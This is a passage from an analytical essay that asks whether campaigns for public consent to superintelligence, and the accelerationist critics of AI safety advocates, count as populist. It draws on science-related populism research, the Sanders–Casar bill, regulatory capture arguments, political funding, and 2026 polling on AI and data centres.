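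Political populists claim that the people should govern. Science-related populists demand two more specific powers for the people, which Mede and Schäfer call decision-making sovereignty and truth-speaking sovereignty. Decision-making sovereignty is authority over what scientists research, how they do it and who pays. Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, made such a demand when he said that research must "generate immediate return to the taxpayer". Truth-speaking sovereignty is authority over what counts as true. On a Canadian radio talk show that Mede and Schäfer discuss, firsthand experience counted as more reliable than academic studies, and an appeal to common sense could end an argument.

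A person can want one of these powers for the public without the other. A taxpayer might want a vote on the research budget but accept whatever the researchers find. Mede and Schäfer would not call her a science-related populist, particularly if she thought scientists were decent people.

They also exclude many other critics of science, including people who worry about the ethical or legal consequences of biotechnology and people with religious objections to some kinds of research. Companies that commissioned studies to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking don't qualify, because they had no intention of handing authority to ordinary people. French radicals who attacked scientific institutions in the 1970s don't qualify either, because they didn't want to replace the scientific method with common sense.

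### What surveys have found

Mede and colleagues later wrote a survey scale for science-related populism. It has eight statements, such as "Scientists are only after their own advantage", with two for each of the four parts (good ordinary people, a bad academic elite, and the two kinds of sovereignty). Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers average each pair of ratings and use the lowest of the four averages as the person's score, the method Wuttke and colleagues favour for political populism.

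Using the lowest score instead of the average matters for supporters of the consent demand. A supporter might average 5 on a public say in scientific decisions, 3 on the virtue of ordinary people, 1.5 on the vices of academics and 1 on letting common sense decide what is true. Her average across the four would be about 2.6, but her final score would be 1, the lowest possible.

In June and July 2019, interviewers read these statements by telephone to 1,050 people in Switzerland. The average score was 2.22, below the midpoint of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.80. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one respondent in six scored 3 or more. So most respondents rejected at least one part of science-related populism, although some may have agreed strongly with the other parts. People with higher scores were more likely to comment about science on social media, which may make their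 views seem more common than they are.

The Swiss result may not apply elsewhere. Trust in science is relatively high in Switzerland, and the survey took place before the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions based on scientific advice. Only 2.6% of calls led to a completed interview, though about three-quarters went unanswered or reached dead numbers. The researchers weighted the sample to correct for some of the imbalance.

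Surveys suggest that some parts of science-related populism are much more popular than others. Oliver and Wood found that 48% of Americans thought ordinary people were perfectly capable of deciding for themselves what is true. Roccato and colleagues found that only 14% of Italians thought people with advanced degrees didn't understand ordinary people's problems. In Germany, 33% wanted people to rely more on common sense and less on scientific studies, according to the organisation Wissenschaft im Dialog. An earlier Swiss survey found that 19% wanted to take part in deciding what scientists research.

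The 19% can be compared with FLI's February 2026 poll, in which 66% of American voters agreed that decisions about AI's role in society require democratic support. The countries and questions differ, so the gap proves little, but it may mean that many people who want a say over AI have no general wish to direct science and regard AI as a political or economic matter.

### Criticism of the concept

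Mede and Schäfer inherit the disputes about the ideational definition, but they don't think that these seriously weaken their own argument.

*Is There Such a Thing as Science-Related Populism?* (2021), a six-page working paper without peer review, made a more specific criticism a year later. It argues that populist opposition to science exists, but that researchers could define it so widely that it includes people who aren't really populists or whose quarrel with science is of a different kind. They could also define it so narrowly that it leaves out much of the criticism of science that people now associate with populism.

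Both warnings apply to AI. If the concept covered everyone who wanted to stop a line of research, the consent demand would be populist by definition, and so would a ban on cloning humans. But if it covered only hostility to universities, it could miss hostility to scientists in industry, who now do much of the most advanced AI research. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but he also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and has the kind of scientific authority that Mede and Schäfer attribute to the academic elite.

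### Where the campaigns stand

The demand for public consent is closest to science-related populism on the question of who should make decisions about research. Mede and Schäfer's concept of decision-making sovereignty includes the right to curtail research in fields that people see as problematic, and a public veto on superintelligence would be an example of that right. Science-related populists also complain that scientists work "behind closed doors", a phrase Bernie Sanders has used about Big Tech CEOs.

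But the campaigners direct this complaint at companies, for keeping a decision about everyone's future to themselves. They seldom criticize scientists for doing research the public dislikes. Demands for participation have spread through many areas of life since the 1960s, including workplaces and the arts, and Mede and Schäfer don't treat them as populist in themselves. Their definition also requires a moral conflict with scientists, which the campaigns' main texts don't contain.

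The campaigners mostly defer to scientists on questions of fact. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an article on his Senate website, Sanders pointed to Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize and described Yoshua Bengio as the most cited living scientist. He also counted Elon Musk among "more than 1,000 AI experts" who had called for a pause, which suggests he wanted as much expert authority as he could get. In May 2026, before talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, he asked the two governments to let "top scientists" agree on "AI redlines" (his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

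Sanders does appeal to common sense. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told the Associated Press in an interview published by the Los Angeles Times. But while a science-related populist would use common sense to dispute scientists' findings, Sanders accepts scientists' account of the danger and uses common sense to decide what to do about it. Similarly, a patient might accept a doctor's diagnosis and decide to stop smoking without further advice.

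Sanders defers to scientists selectively, though. When he introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, he said that "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity", according to the Orlando Advocate. Many scientists do think so, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the danger. Scientists have not reached the consensus that Sanders's statement implied.

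The FLI statement has a similar asymmetry, because disagreement among scientists keeps the prohibition in place. This is a reasonable way to treat a risk of irreversible harm, but it is a rule about who bears the burden of proof, so a campaigner who adopts it can't claim to be simply following the science.

The campaigns therefore make at most one of the two demands that define science-related populism. Accelerationists attack AI safety experts as an elite, but they aim that charge at the campaigns.

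### When scientists agree and the public refuses

If scientists broadly agreed that a particular design for superintelligence was safe and controllable, but most of the public still opposed building it, the prohibition called for in the 2025 statement would stay. A critic could reasonably ask what the public knows that the scientists don't, and would probably call refusing to lift it populist.

The public might withhold consent without claiming to know anything about safety. People could accept the scientists' conclusion and still fear for their jobs, or object to a private company owning the most powerful technology in the world. They might not want machines to make most discoveries, however reliably. These objections aren't about safety in the scientists' sense, so safety research can't refute them.

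Switzerland offers a rough precedent. In 2005, 55.7% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. A national research programme then studied the crops' risks and benefits, and concluded in 2012 that the commercially grown varieties it had assessed harmed neither health nor the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has done so several more times since. Farmers had an economic reason to support it, since they could sell Swiss produce as free of genetic modification.

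The moratorium had been in force for more than a decade when the 2019 survey found an average of 2.22 for science-related populism. A country can evidently refuse a technology that its own researchers consider safe without many of its citizens being hostile to science. But the Swiss gave up much less by refusing the crops, since they could eat well without them, whereas refusing superintelligence might mean giving up medical treatments that nobody could otherwise discover.

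The refusal would become populist if people argued that scientists must be wrong about safety because ordinary people could sense the danger. It could also become populist in a subtler way. Mede and Schäfer discuss a study of Finnish right-wing websites whose users accepted the scientific method but believed that corrupt researchers were misapplying it. The users wanted to replace these researchers with ones they trusted. Campaigners who had spent years demanding a consensus could similarly dismiss it as bought by AI companies.

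Campaigners would sometimes be right to distrust a declared consensus, since companies pay many of the leading researchers and tobacco firms once funded misleading science. A fair check would be to ask which scientists had agreed, who had paid them and whether independent researchers had reached the same conclusion. If independent researchers had, and campaigners still insisted that the real scientists must be on their side, the campaigners would be treating the consensus as Müller's populists treat a lost election.

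### Technopopulism

Another interpretation is that the campaigns combine populism with technocracy, so their appeal to scientists does not make them less populist. The political theorists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti call such combinations technopopulism. In *Technopopulism* (2021), they argue that politicians in Western democracies increasingly compete by claiming both to represent the people as a whole and to have the competence to solve their problems. This has partly replaced competition between parties that represented particular classes, faiths or ideologies.

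Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti's examples include Tony Blair's New Labour, Emmanuel Macron's party in France and the Five Star Movement. Blair claimed to speak for the whole nation and promised "what works". Five Star's founders thought citizens could govern better than professional politicians by pooling their knowledge over the internet. In these cases the people's will and the expert solution are supposed to agree. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti think this makes politics both emptier and more bitter, because a rival who doesn't stand for different values can only be incompetent or dishonest.

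Some of the campaigners' language fits this account. FLI and Sanders both present their cause as above party politics and shared by the people and the scientists. In September 2026, polls showed public support for restraint and many prominent researchers were warning about AI, so campaigners could easily believe that the public and the experts wanted the same thing.

But the statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, don't depend on scientists and the public agreeing, and they matter most when the two disagree. Technopopulists fuse the will of the people with expert knowledge, while FLI's signatories treat them as separate conditions, one of which could be met without the other. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti also write about parties that win office and make policy on every subject, whereas the statement concerns one technology. Its signatories don't ask to govern,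 and they can go on disagreeing about taxes and abortion. "Technopopulism" fairly describes how some campaigners talk, but it poorly describes what the statement would do.

### Scientists in the Sanders–Casar bill

The bill looks like a stronger example of the mixture. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announcing it combines his appeal to the people against "Big Tech oligarchs" with plans for a board of AI experts. Sanders and Casar say the board would give the new Department of Artificial Intelligence "independent scientific and technical advice".

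However, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, scientists would serve only "as advisers" to a department whose secretary, like other cabinet members, would be chosen by an elected president. American regulators already work like this, and they can overrule their advisers. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although none of its outside advisers had voted in its favour. Representative Greg Casar's complaint that AI was less regulated than "the average food truck" is about a gap in ordinary regulation.

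On superintelligence itself, the bill is less technocratic than the FLI statement, because no scientific consensus could lift its ban. OpenAI's position is nearly the reverse. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the company has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve. Under that plan, progress in safety would be enough to raise the limits, and the public would have no separate say.

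For AI below that level, the experts would have more influence, though only through the secretary. A president who wanted faster development could end the pause quickly by appointing a secretary who would write lenient rules. The sponsors have reason to worry about this, since Casar says Trump wants to encourage superintelligence.

The experts would probably matter most in deciding what the ban covered. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to judge when improvements across a broad range of abilities had gone too far. The bill's definition of superintelligence leaves much to interpretation, and few officials could tell without expert help whether a new system surpassed humans in most fields. Congress would have prohibited superintelligence, but the department and its advisers would decide in practice which systems were illegal.

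## Do accelerationists make a populist case against safety advocates?

If a government department and its scientific advisers decided which AI systems were illegal, a few people would be choosing for everyone, and the campaigners accuse AI companies of doing the same. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible with few restrictions, made this complaint two years before the 2025 statement. Most of them meet the first part of the test, anti-elitism, and some meet the second, moral antagonism. But they say little about the people, and when they mention them, they usually mean customers, startups or the nation rather than a public with one will. Donald Trump comes closest to populism, mainly because of what he says about himself.

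### Andreessen's enemies

The fullest version of the complaint comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He opens with "We are being lied to", which Fortune (2023) called "ur-populist", or populist in the most basic way. Later he writes "We have enemies", and his list includes bureaucracy, monopolies, central planning and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", which he describes as "unelected, and unaccountable". FLI's open letter had made a similar complaint about "unelected tech leaders" seven months earlier. Andreessen also counts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" that he says has lasted six decades.

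He says that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. If he kept to that, the manifesto would fail the second part of the test. But "unelected" must refer to the people who hold those ideas, since nobody elects a worldview. He also writes that preventing AI that could have saved lives is "a form of murder" and that "our elites" want "more suffering and death". In other passages he treats his opponents as people captured by bad ideas and promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted. On the whole he seems to think that most of them are misled and a few are something worse.

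Andreessen borrows his argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who believed that no central authority can have the knowledge needed to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. The argument would therefore mostly hold even if every regulator were kind and careful. Like Sanders, Andreessen condemns people more harshly than his argument requires.

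The manifesto is much less populist in how it treats the people. Andreessen's "we" are the Techno-Optimists, a movement anyone can join, and he wants the rest of the public to buy and sell freely. He praises individualism, merit and greatness, and titles one section "Becoming Technological Supermen". Another of his enemies is Nietzsche's Last Man, a comfortable person who no longer wants anything great. A populist would normally defend ordinary people who want a quiet life. Andreessen's attitude is closer to what Mudde calls elitism, and his list of "patron saints" includes Vilfredo Pareto, who thought that a minority always rules. The list also includes Martin Gurri, who wrote about the public's revolt against elites, so the manifesto isn't consistent on this.

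He also does not defer to common sense on scientific questions, as a science-related populist would. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on "the ignorance of experts", but he challenges experts by appealing to the scientific method rather than everyday experience.

### Regulatory capture

Later accelerationists have relied more on the specific charge of regulatory capture, in which firms shape their industry's rules to shut out rivals. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition.

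Suppose that new safety rules cost every AI developer a hypothetical $5 million a year in testing and paperwork. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but half of revenue for a startup that brings in $10 million. The large company might happily pay it to be rid of the startup and could truthfully say that it supported safety, so regulatory capture doesn't require anyone to lie.

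Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, applied the idea to startups, which they call "Little Tech". They wrote that established companies can "wire the government against startup competitors" and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them". This is anti-elitist, but it hardly draws a moral division between large companies and startups, because they add that today's dominant companies were once startups. On their account, almost any firm that grew large enough would be tempted to do the same. They present higher living standards for "regular Americans" as a benefit of the policy, but don't claim that regular Americans have asked for it.

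They are also fairly open about lobbying for an interest. They divide politicians into supporters of startups, opponents, and those in between, with whom they promise to work "in good faith". Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, replied that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees since December 2023, mostly into one that served the cryptocurrency industry. Andreessen also sat on Meta's board at the time, which makes him an odd spokesman for small companies against large ones. His position doesn't refute the theory of capture, but it is a reason to check who would gain from deregulation as well as from regulation.

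### Vance and Sacks

Vice President J.D. Vance made the argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), and that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often" companies that were already ahead. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules are "for the benefit of our people" or of the incumbent.

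Of the capture arguments, this one comes closest to contrasting the people with an elite. But Vance framed it as a question to ask about each proposal, and a particular rule might turn out to benefit the public. By "our people" he meant the citizens of a country, including those who want regulation. He also promised laws that would keep large and small companies "on a level playing field", which a populist attacking a corrupt elite would be unlikely to offer.

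Listeners mostly treated Vance's speech as being about policy. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praises it as a rejection of European caution and calls the other side "anti-innovation interest groups". Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and takes catastrophic risk seriously, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that one plausible interpretation was that Vance wanted any safety regulation to be very light.

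On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

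"Fear-mongering" is a moral accusation because it implies that Anthropic frightens people for gain. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vance.

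Sacks's claim about the states is hard to believe, because legislators in all 50 introduced AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes that have little to do with Anthropic's warnings. The capture theory also does not fit well with the main law that Anthropic supported. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A company trying to crush startups would have little reason to back a law that mostly spares them. Sacks could reply that such thresholds tend to fall once a law exists, or that a patchwork of state laws burdens small companies even if each law is mild.

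Capture is an even weaker explanation for the demand to ban superintelligence. Licensing rules let an incumbent keep building while its rivals struggle, but a ban would also stop the incumbent, and the companies closest to superintelligence would lose the most. Capture is a more plausible explanation for the Sanders–Casar bill's pause on advanced AI. If companies could keep selling their existing models while nobody could train better ones, the pause would protect today's leaders from newcomers.

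### The case without hidden motives

Accelerationists can make a stronger argument that doesn't accuse anyone of fear-mongering. Most of the benefits of a new technology go to the people who use it. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create. If superintelligence would cure diseases, a ban would withhold the cures from everyone, including people who would gladly accept the risk. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so if AI could end it, a two-year delay would lead to about 1.2 million deaths. The people asking for this delay are also unelected. They are a fairly small network of scientists, nonprofits and donors, many of whom live in rich countries and would be little harmed by it.

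Andreessen also treats consent as an individual choice made in a market, where a "willing buyer meets willing seller". On this view, hundreds of millions of people have already consented to AI by using it, and a collective veto would let the cautious decide for everyone else.

But buying a product shows only the buyer's consent. If superintelligence could kill people who had never used it, other people's purchases would not count as their consent. Andreessen would presumably answer that the danger is imaginary, so the dispute about consent depends partly on the dispute about risk.

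The argument is also weaker against a ban on superintelligence than against a general pause, since the 2025 statement would leave researchers free to use less powerful AI to look for cures. Campaigners can't impose a ban themselves. But the accelerationists are right that the statement would give unelected scientists a veto.

### Trump's strong president

Trump has made few arguments of this kind. On 14 September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew, he wrote on his social network that the "only control or 'guardrails'" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also told critics of AI to "BEWARE!"

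Later that day Trump dismissed the fear of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI* (Corky, 2026), a Drudge Retort post, includes an Axios passage in which he puts it on a par with claims of Russian election interference and with his impeachments. He added that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces" would not stop AI development. This is clear moral antagonism, because Trump treats the warnings as another plot by skilful enemies. But he doesn't say who they are, and the description could cover Amodei, the Democrats or a foreign government.

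The line about the strong president resembles the exclusive claim to represent the people that Müller describes, because it leaves no role for Congress, the courts or the scientists. But Trump bases the claim on his strength and intelligence and doesn't mention the will of the people, which would have been awkward to cite when polls showed more Americans favouring restraint than speed. His post fits Weyland's definition better, because he is a personal leader who addresses his followers directly and asks them to trust him instead of an institution.

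Eight days later he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. He probably meant AI in general, because he said in the same speech that official documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super", since "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The quote is therefore weak evidence that he wants machines that outperform all humans. His attack in that speech on a "globalist scheme to control" AI is more populist, because it sets the nation against a foreign elite.

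The industry's own political committees talk very differently. The largest, a super PAC network called Leading the Future, backs candidates of both parties who prefer one national set of AI rules to many state ones. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, its co-strategist Zac Moffatt speaks of "pro-innovation candidates". In September he promised policies that would "protect workers, families, and communities", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. He names no elite. The network relies on billionaires' money, so it has little reason to stir up resentment of the rich.

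### Applying the test

| Text or speaker | Anti-elitism | Moral antagonism | A unitary people | Rule by the general will | Exclusive claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Vance, February 2025 | Mildly | Hinted | Partly | No | No |
| Sacks, October 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
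| Trump, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Nearly |
| Leading the Future, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these texts passes the fourth part, so none is populist by Mudde's definition. Sacks may have left out the general will because a social media post is short, so its absence is little evidence about his other beliefs. Andreessen had more space, and in his manifesto of about 5,000 words he rejects the idea that any central authority could know what people want. The manifesto contains more moral antagonism than either of FLI's two texts, and about as much as Sanders's speeches.

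The speakers differ on who the people are. They are users and inventors for Andreessen, startups for Sacks, and the nation in competition with China for Trump. Vance added workers, promising a "pro-worker growth path". These groups don't all want the same thing, since a customer might enjoy a cheap service that put a worker out of a job. Vance denied the conflict, saying AI "will never replace human beings".

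### Who is paying?

Accelerationists say rich donors pay for the safety movement, and Sanders says the AI industry is using its money to win elections. There is good evidence for both claims.

| Organisation | What it wants | Money | Main known source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light, national AI rules | More than $125 million raised in 2025, and more than $140 million in total by April 2026 | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen and Horowitz |
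| Public First Action | More government oversight of AI | $80 million raised by the end of September 2026 | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence, among other things | Endowment of $665.8 million in 2021, and an advertising budget of up to $8 million in 2026 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |

Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* gives the 2025 total for Leading the Future, and Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* gives the later total. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the figures for Public First Action. The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because an endowment can last for decades, while a super PAC exists to spend its money on elections.

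The two super PAC networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs". Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Scripps News reports that one committee, funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him. Bores also said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

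Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million by 26 October and had $34 million left at its last report. The Intercept found that the group had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September.

Most of the network's candidates in close races lost, including the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who had more than $2 million of its support. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First is a rival, however, and Republicans did badly across the country that year. Leading the Future also backed dozens of winners, though most of its money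 went to candidates whom everyone expected to win. On the other side, Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million each against a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, and both candidates lost.

Scripps's figures partly support Sacks, since an AI company did give about $40 million to Public First, which wants more regulation. But Public First wants oversight rather than a ban, and it had raised less than the network funded by Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president. Vance asked whether dominant companies were behind the demand for regulation, and by 2026 some of the money on both sides came from people who ran or owned large shares in those companies.

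The most detailed attack on the movement's donors appeared in From the New World, a partisan newsletter, the day after Vance's speech. It claims that the billionaires Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz "almost entirely funded" the safety movement, and alleges "collusion" between the movement and Anthropic. Some of this is true. Bankman-Fried's companies, which collapsed in fraud, had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and Moskovitz has long been the largest donor to AI safety research. The newsletter does not mention that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

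The rest of the claim is less convincing. Bankman-Fried's main charitable fund operated for less than a year, so he was probably never the movement's largest sponsor. Moskovitz's foundation has mostly paid for research and policy work, and the biggest gift to the leading campaign for a ban came from Buterin. Shared donors can explain why safety researchers and Anthropic's founders know one another and think alike, but they don't prove a plan to shut out competitors. FLI's campaign would also stop Anthropic from building what it hopes to build.

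Accelerationists are right that rich people have paid for much of the safety movement, but rich people have also paid for much of accelerationism, on a similar scale.

### A critique from the left

In December 2025 the Irish academic James O'Sullivan made a third version of the complaint. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that talk of superintelligence is itself "a strategy for power". He thinks the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems, and that company leaders can demand enormous investment and resist ordinary oversight by presenting themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. Meanwhile, he argues, the public neglects existing harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers' every movement.

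O'Sullivan also blames the safety movement. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, gave the idea of superintelligence donors and a route into government. He argues that superintelligence became a leading concern because "a well-resourced movement" had money and access, and that experts never broadly agreed it was urgent. Andreessen would probably agree with much of this, though he wants fewer rules and O'Sullivan wants more.

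O'Sullivan's best evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman because it thought he had not been candid. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's unusual structure could not restrain it when a lot of money was at stake, but weaker evidence that the warnings were a strategy, because people at a badly governed company can still be sincerely worried.

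The critique applies much better to companies than to campaigners for a ban. O'Sullivan attacks the ideas that superintelligence is inevitable and that only certain experts can be trusted to build it, and the campaigners deny both. They also haven't ignored present harms, which the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* covers as well as superintelligence. His point about government attention is stronger. He notes that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks, and that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order put its strictest requirements on the developers of very large models.

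O'Sullivan is strongly anti-elitist and calls AI governance "feudal". He is also suspicious of motives, describing the focus on catastrophe as "neither accidental nor benign". But he doesn't meet the other three parts of the test. He writes of "publics" in the plural, and he wants workers, Indigenous communities and citizens' assemblies to make different decisions about the systems that affect them, without expecting them to agree. He also thinks citizens should be able to decide about "even the pursuit of AGI itself" (AI as capable as humans in general), which is close to what the campaigners want.

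### Anthropic on every list

The three camps define the elite differently. Campaigners for a ban mean the heads of AI companies. Accelerationists mean safety experts, regulators and any company that asks for rules. O'Sullivan means both the companies and the wealthy movement that takes their talk of extinction seriously.

Anthropic is on all three lists. Sanders wrote to Amodei as one of the men racing towards disaster, Sacks accused the company of frightening people to hurt startups, and O'Sullivan calls its emphasis on safety "elaborate safety theatre". These accusations can't all be completely right. Sanders treats Anthropic's warnings as evidence of danger, which is a mistake if they are a trick to win favourable rules. If they are sincere, Sacks and O'Sullivan have misjudged the company. But a company can be both sincere and self-interested, in which case each critic would be partly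 right.

FLI's signatories and Andreessen both object to unelected people deciding for everyone else, and both call their own side "pro-human." Opponents can share this complaint because it doesn't depend on which technology policy they prefer. Similarly, Tony Blair's government and the Countryside Alliance each accused the other of being the elite.

Superintelligence makes the argument especially easy to reverse because either choice would affect everyone. If a company builds it, people who never agreed will live with the result, and if a government bans it, people who wanted it will go without. People who expect superintelligence to be safe and useful will tend to see the campaigners as the few imposing on the many, while people who expect it to be dangerous will tend to see the companies that way. Their shared distrust of elites doesn't settle which side is right about the danger.

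## Has wider public anger at AI changed the demand for consent?

Most Americans who are angry about AI are worried about their jobs, their children and their electricity bills, not superintelligence. In 2026 many of them voted against data centres near their homes. Journalists call this mood "AI populism". It has brought the campaigners allies and attention, and politicians now use similar language to promise residents a say over data centres. The demand for consent to superintelligence has gained much less from this mood.

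### What journalists mean by AI populism

The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". She writes that AI populists think out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public for sinister reasons, such as replacing workers and watching the population. They hardly care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or driverless taxis are a little safer, because they object to the change in society.

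Some of this matches the academic definition. Billionaires with sinister aims are a corrupt elite, so Sun's AI populists meet its first two parts, and the phrase "unwilling public" suggests a people with one opinion. But they need not believe that ordinary people are virtuous, that the popular will should decide policy, or that one movement alone speaks for the people. They could just want to be left alone. The academic definition also doesn't involve technology, so a leader who claimed to embody the people's will and promised them superintelligence would fit Mudde's definition despite being the opposite of a populist under Sun's.

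The consent demand overlaps with Sun's definition of AI populism in the word "unwilling", since FLI's signatories also complain that companies are going ahead without asking the public. But their statement begins by granting that AI tools could bring health and prosperity, which Sun's AI populists would consider beside the point.

Others use "populist" to describe an electoral strategy. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists AI Populists as one of six groups in American AI politics, made up of tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. In her summary, they believe that "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology". They want to make the industry's money politically toxic and make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Blaze Media's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026) gives a hostile version, in which "left elites" don't object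 to the technology and only want to control it themselves.

The disagreement matters for consent because people who resist AI altogether would presumably never agree to superintelligence. People who object to AI's owners might agree if the owners changed, for example if the public held half the shares, as Sanders has proposed.

Both accounts are probably right about different people. Sun mostly describes angry citizens, while Gage describes organisations that want their votes. Sun also expects politicians to use AI as a new reason for policies they already favoured, and says "because AI" has replaced "because China".

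### How unpopular AI is

In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the reverse. In November, two-thirds of midterm voters thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to the NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two figures don't measure how much opinion changed, because the questions differed and midterm voters aren't a cross-section of all voters. Opinion may well have soured between the polls, after a summer of AI-enabled hacks and a long fight over data centres.

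Neither question mentions superintelligence or consent, so an illustrator who has lost work to image generators and a scientist who fears extinction would give the same answer. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Many people say they are concerned about human survival when a pollster asks directly, but they can sincerely hold that concern and still worry more about paying the rent.

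The general anger does share a complaint about powerlessness with the demand for consent. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said voters felt the world was spinning faster and "less and less in their control" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The journalist Astead Herndon, quoted in Semafor's *The year tech started losing*, wrote that people don't want to feel like "guinea pigs in an experiment". Consent separates a volunteer from a guinea pig, so Herndon was making the campaigners' argument about authority without mentioning superintelligence.

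### Data centres and the right to refuse

Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In August, academics who surveyed 1,000 adults found 65% opposed, including 52% of Republicans. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that when asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

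Sun counts these protests as AI populism, but a resident worried about the water supply need not have any view about elites. People asked for a reason may, however, name the nearest harm first, even if they have others in mind. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who thought it would help were more open to one. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban, said data centres represented people's fear of being replaced and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs".

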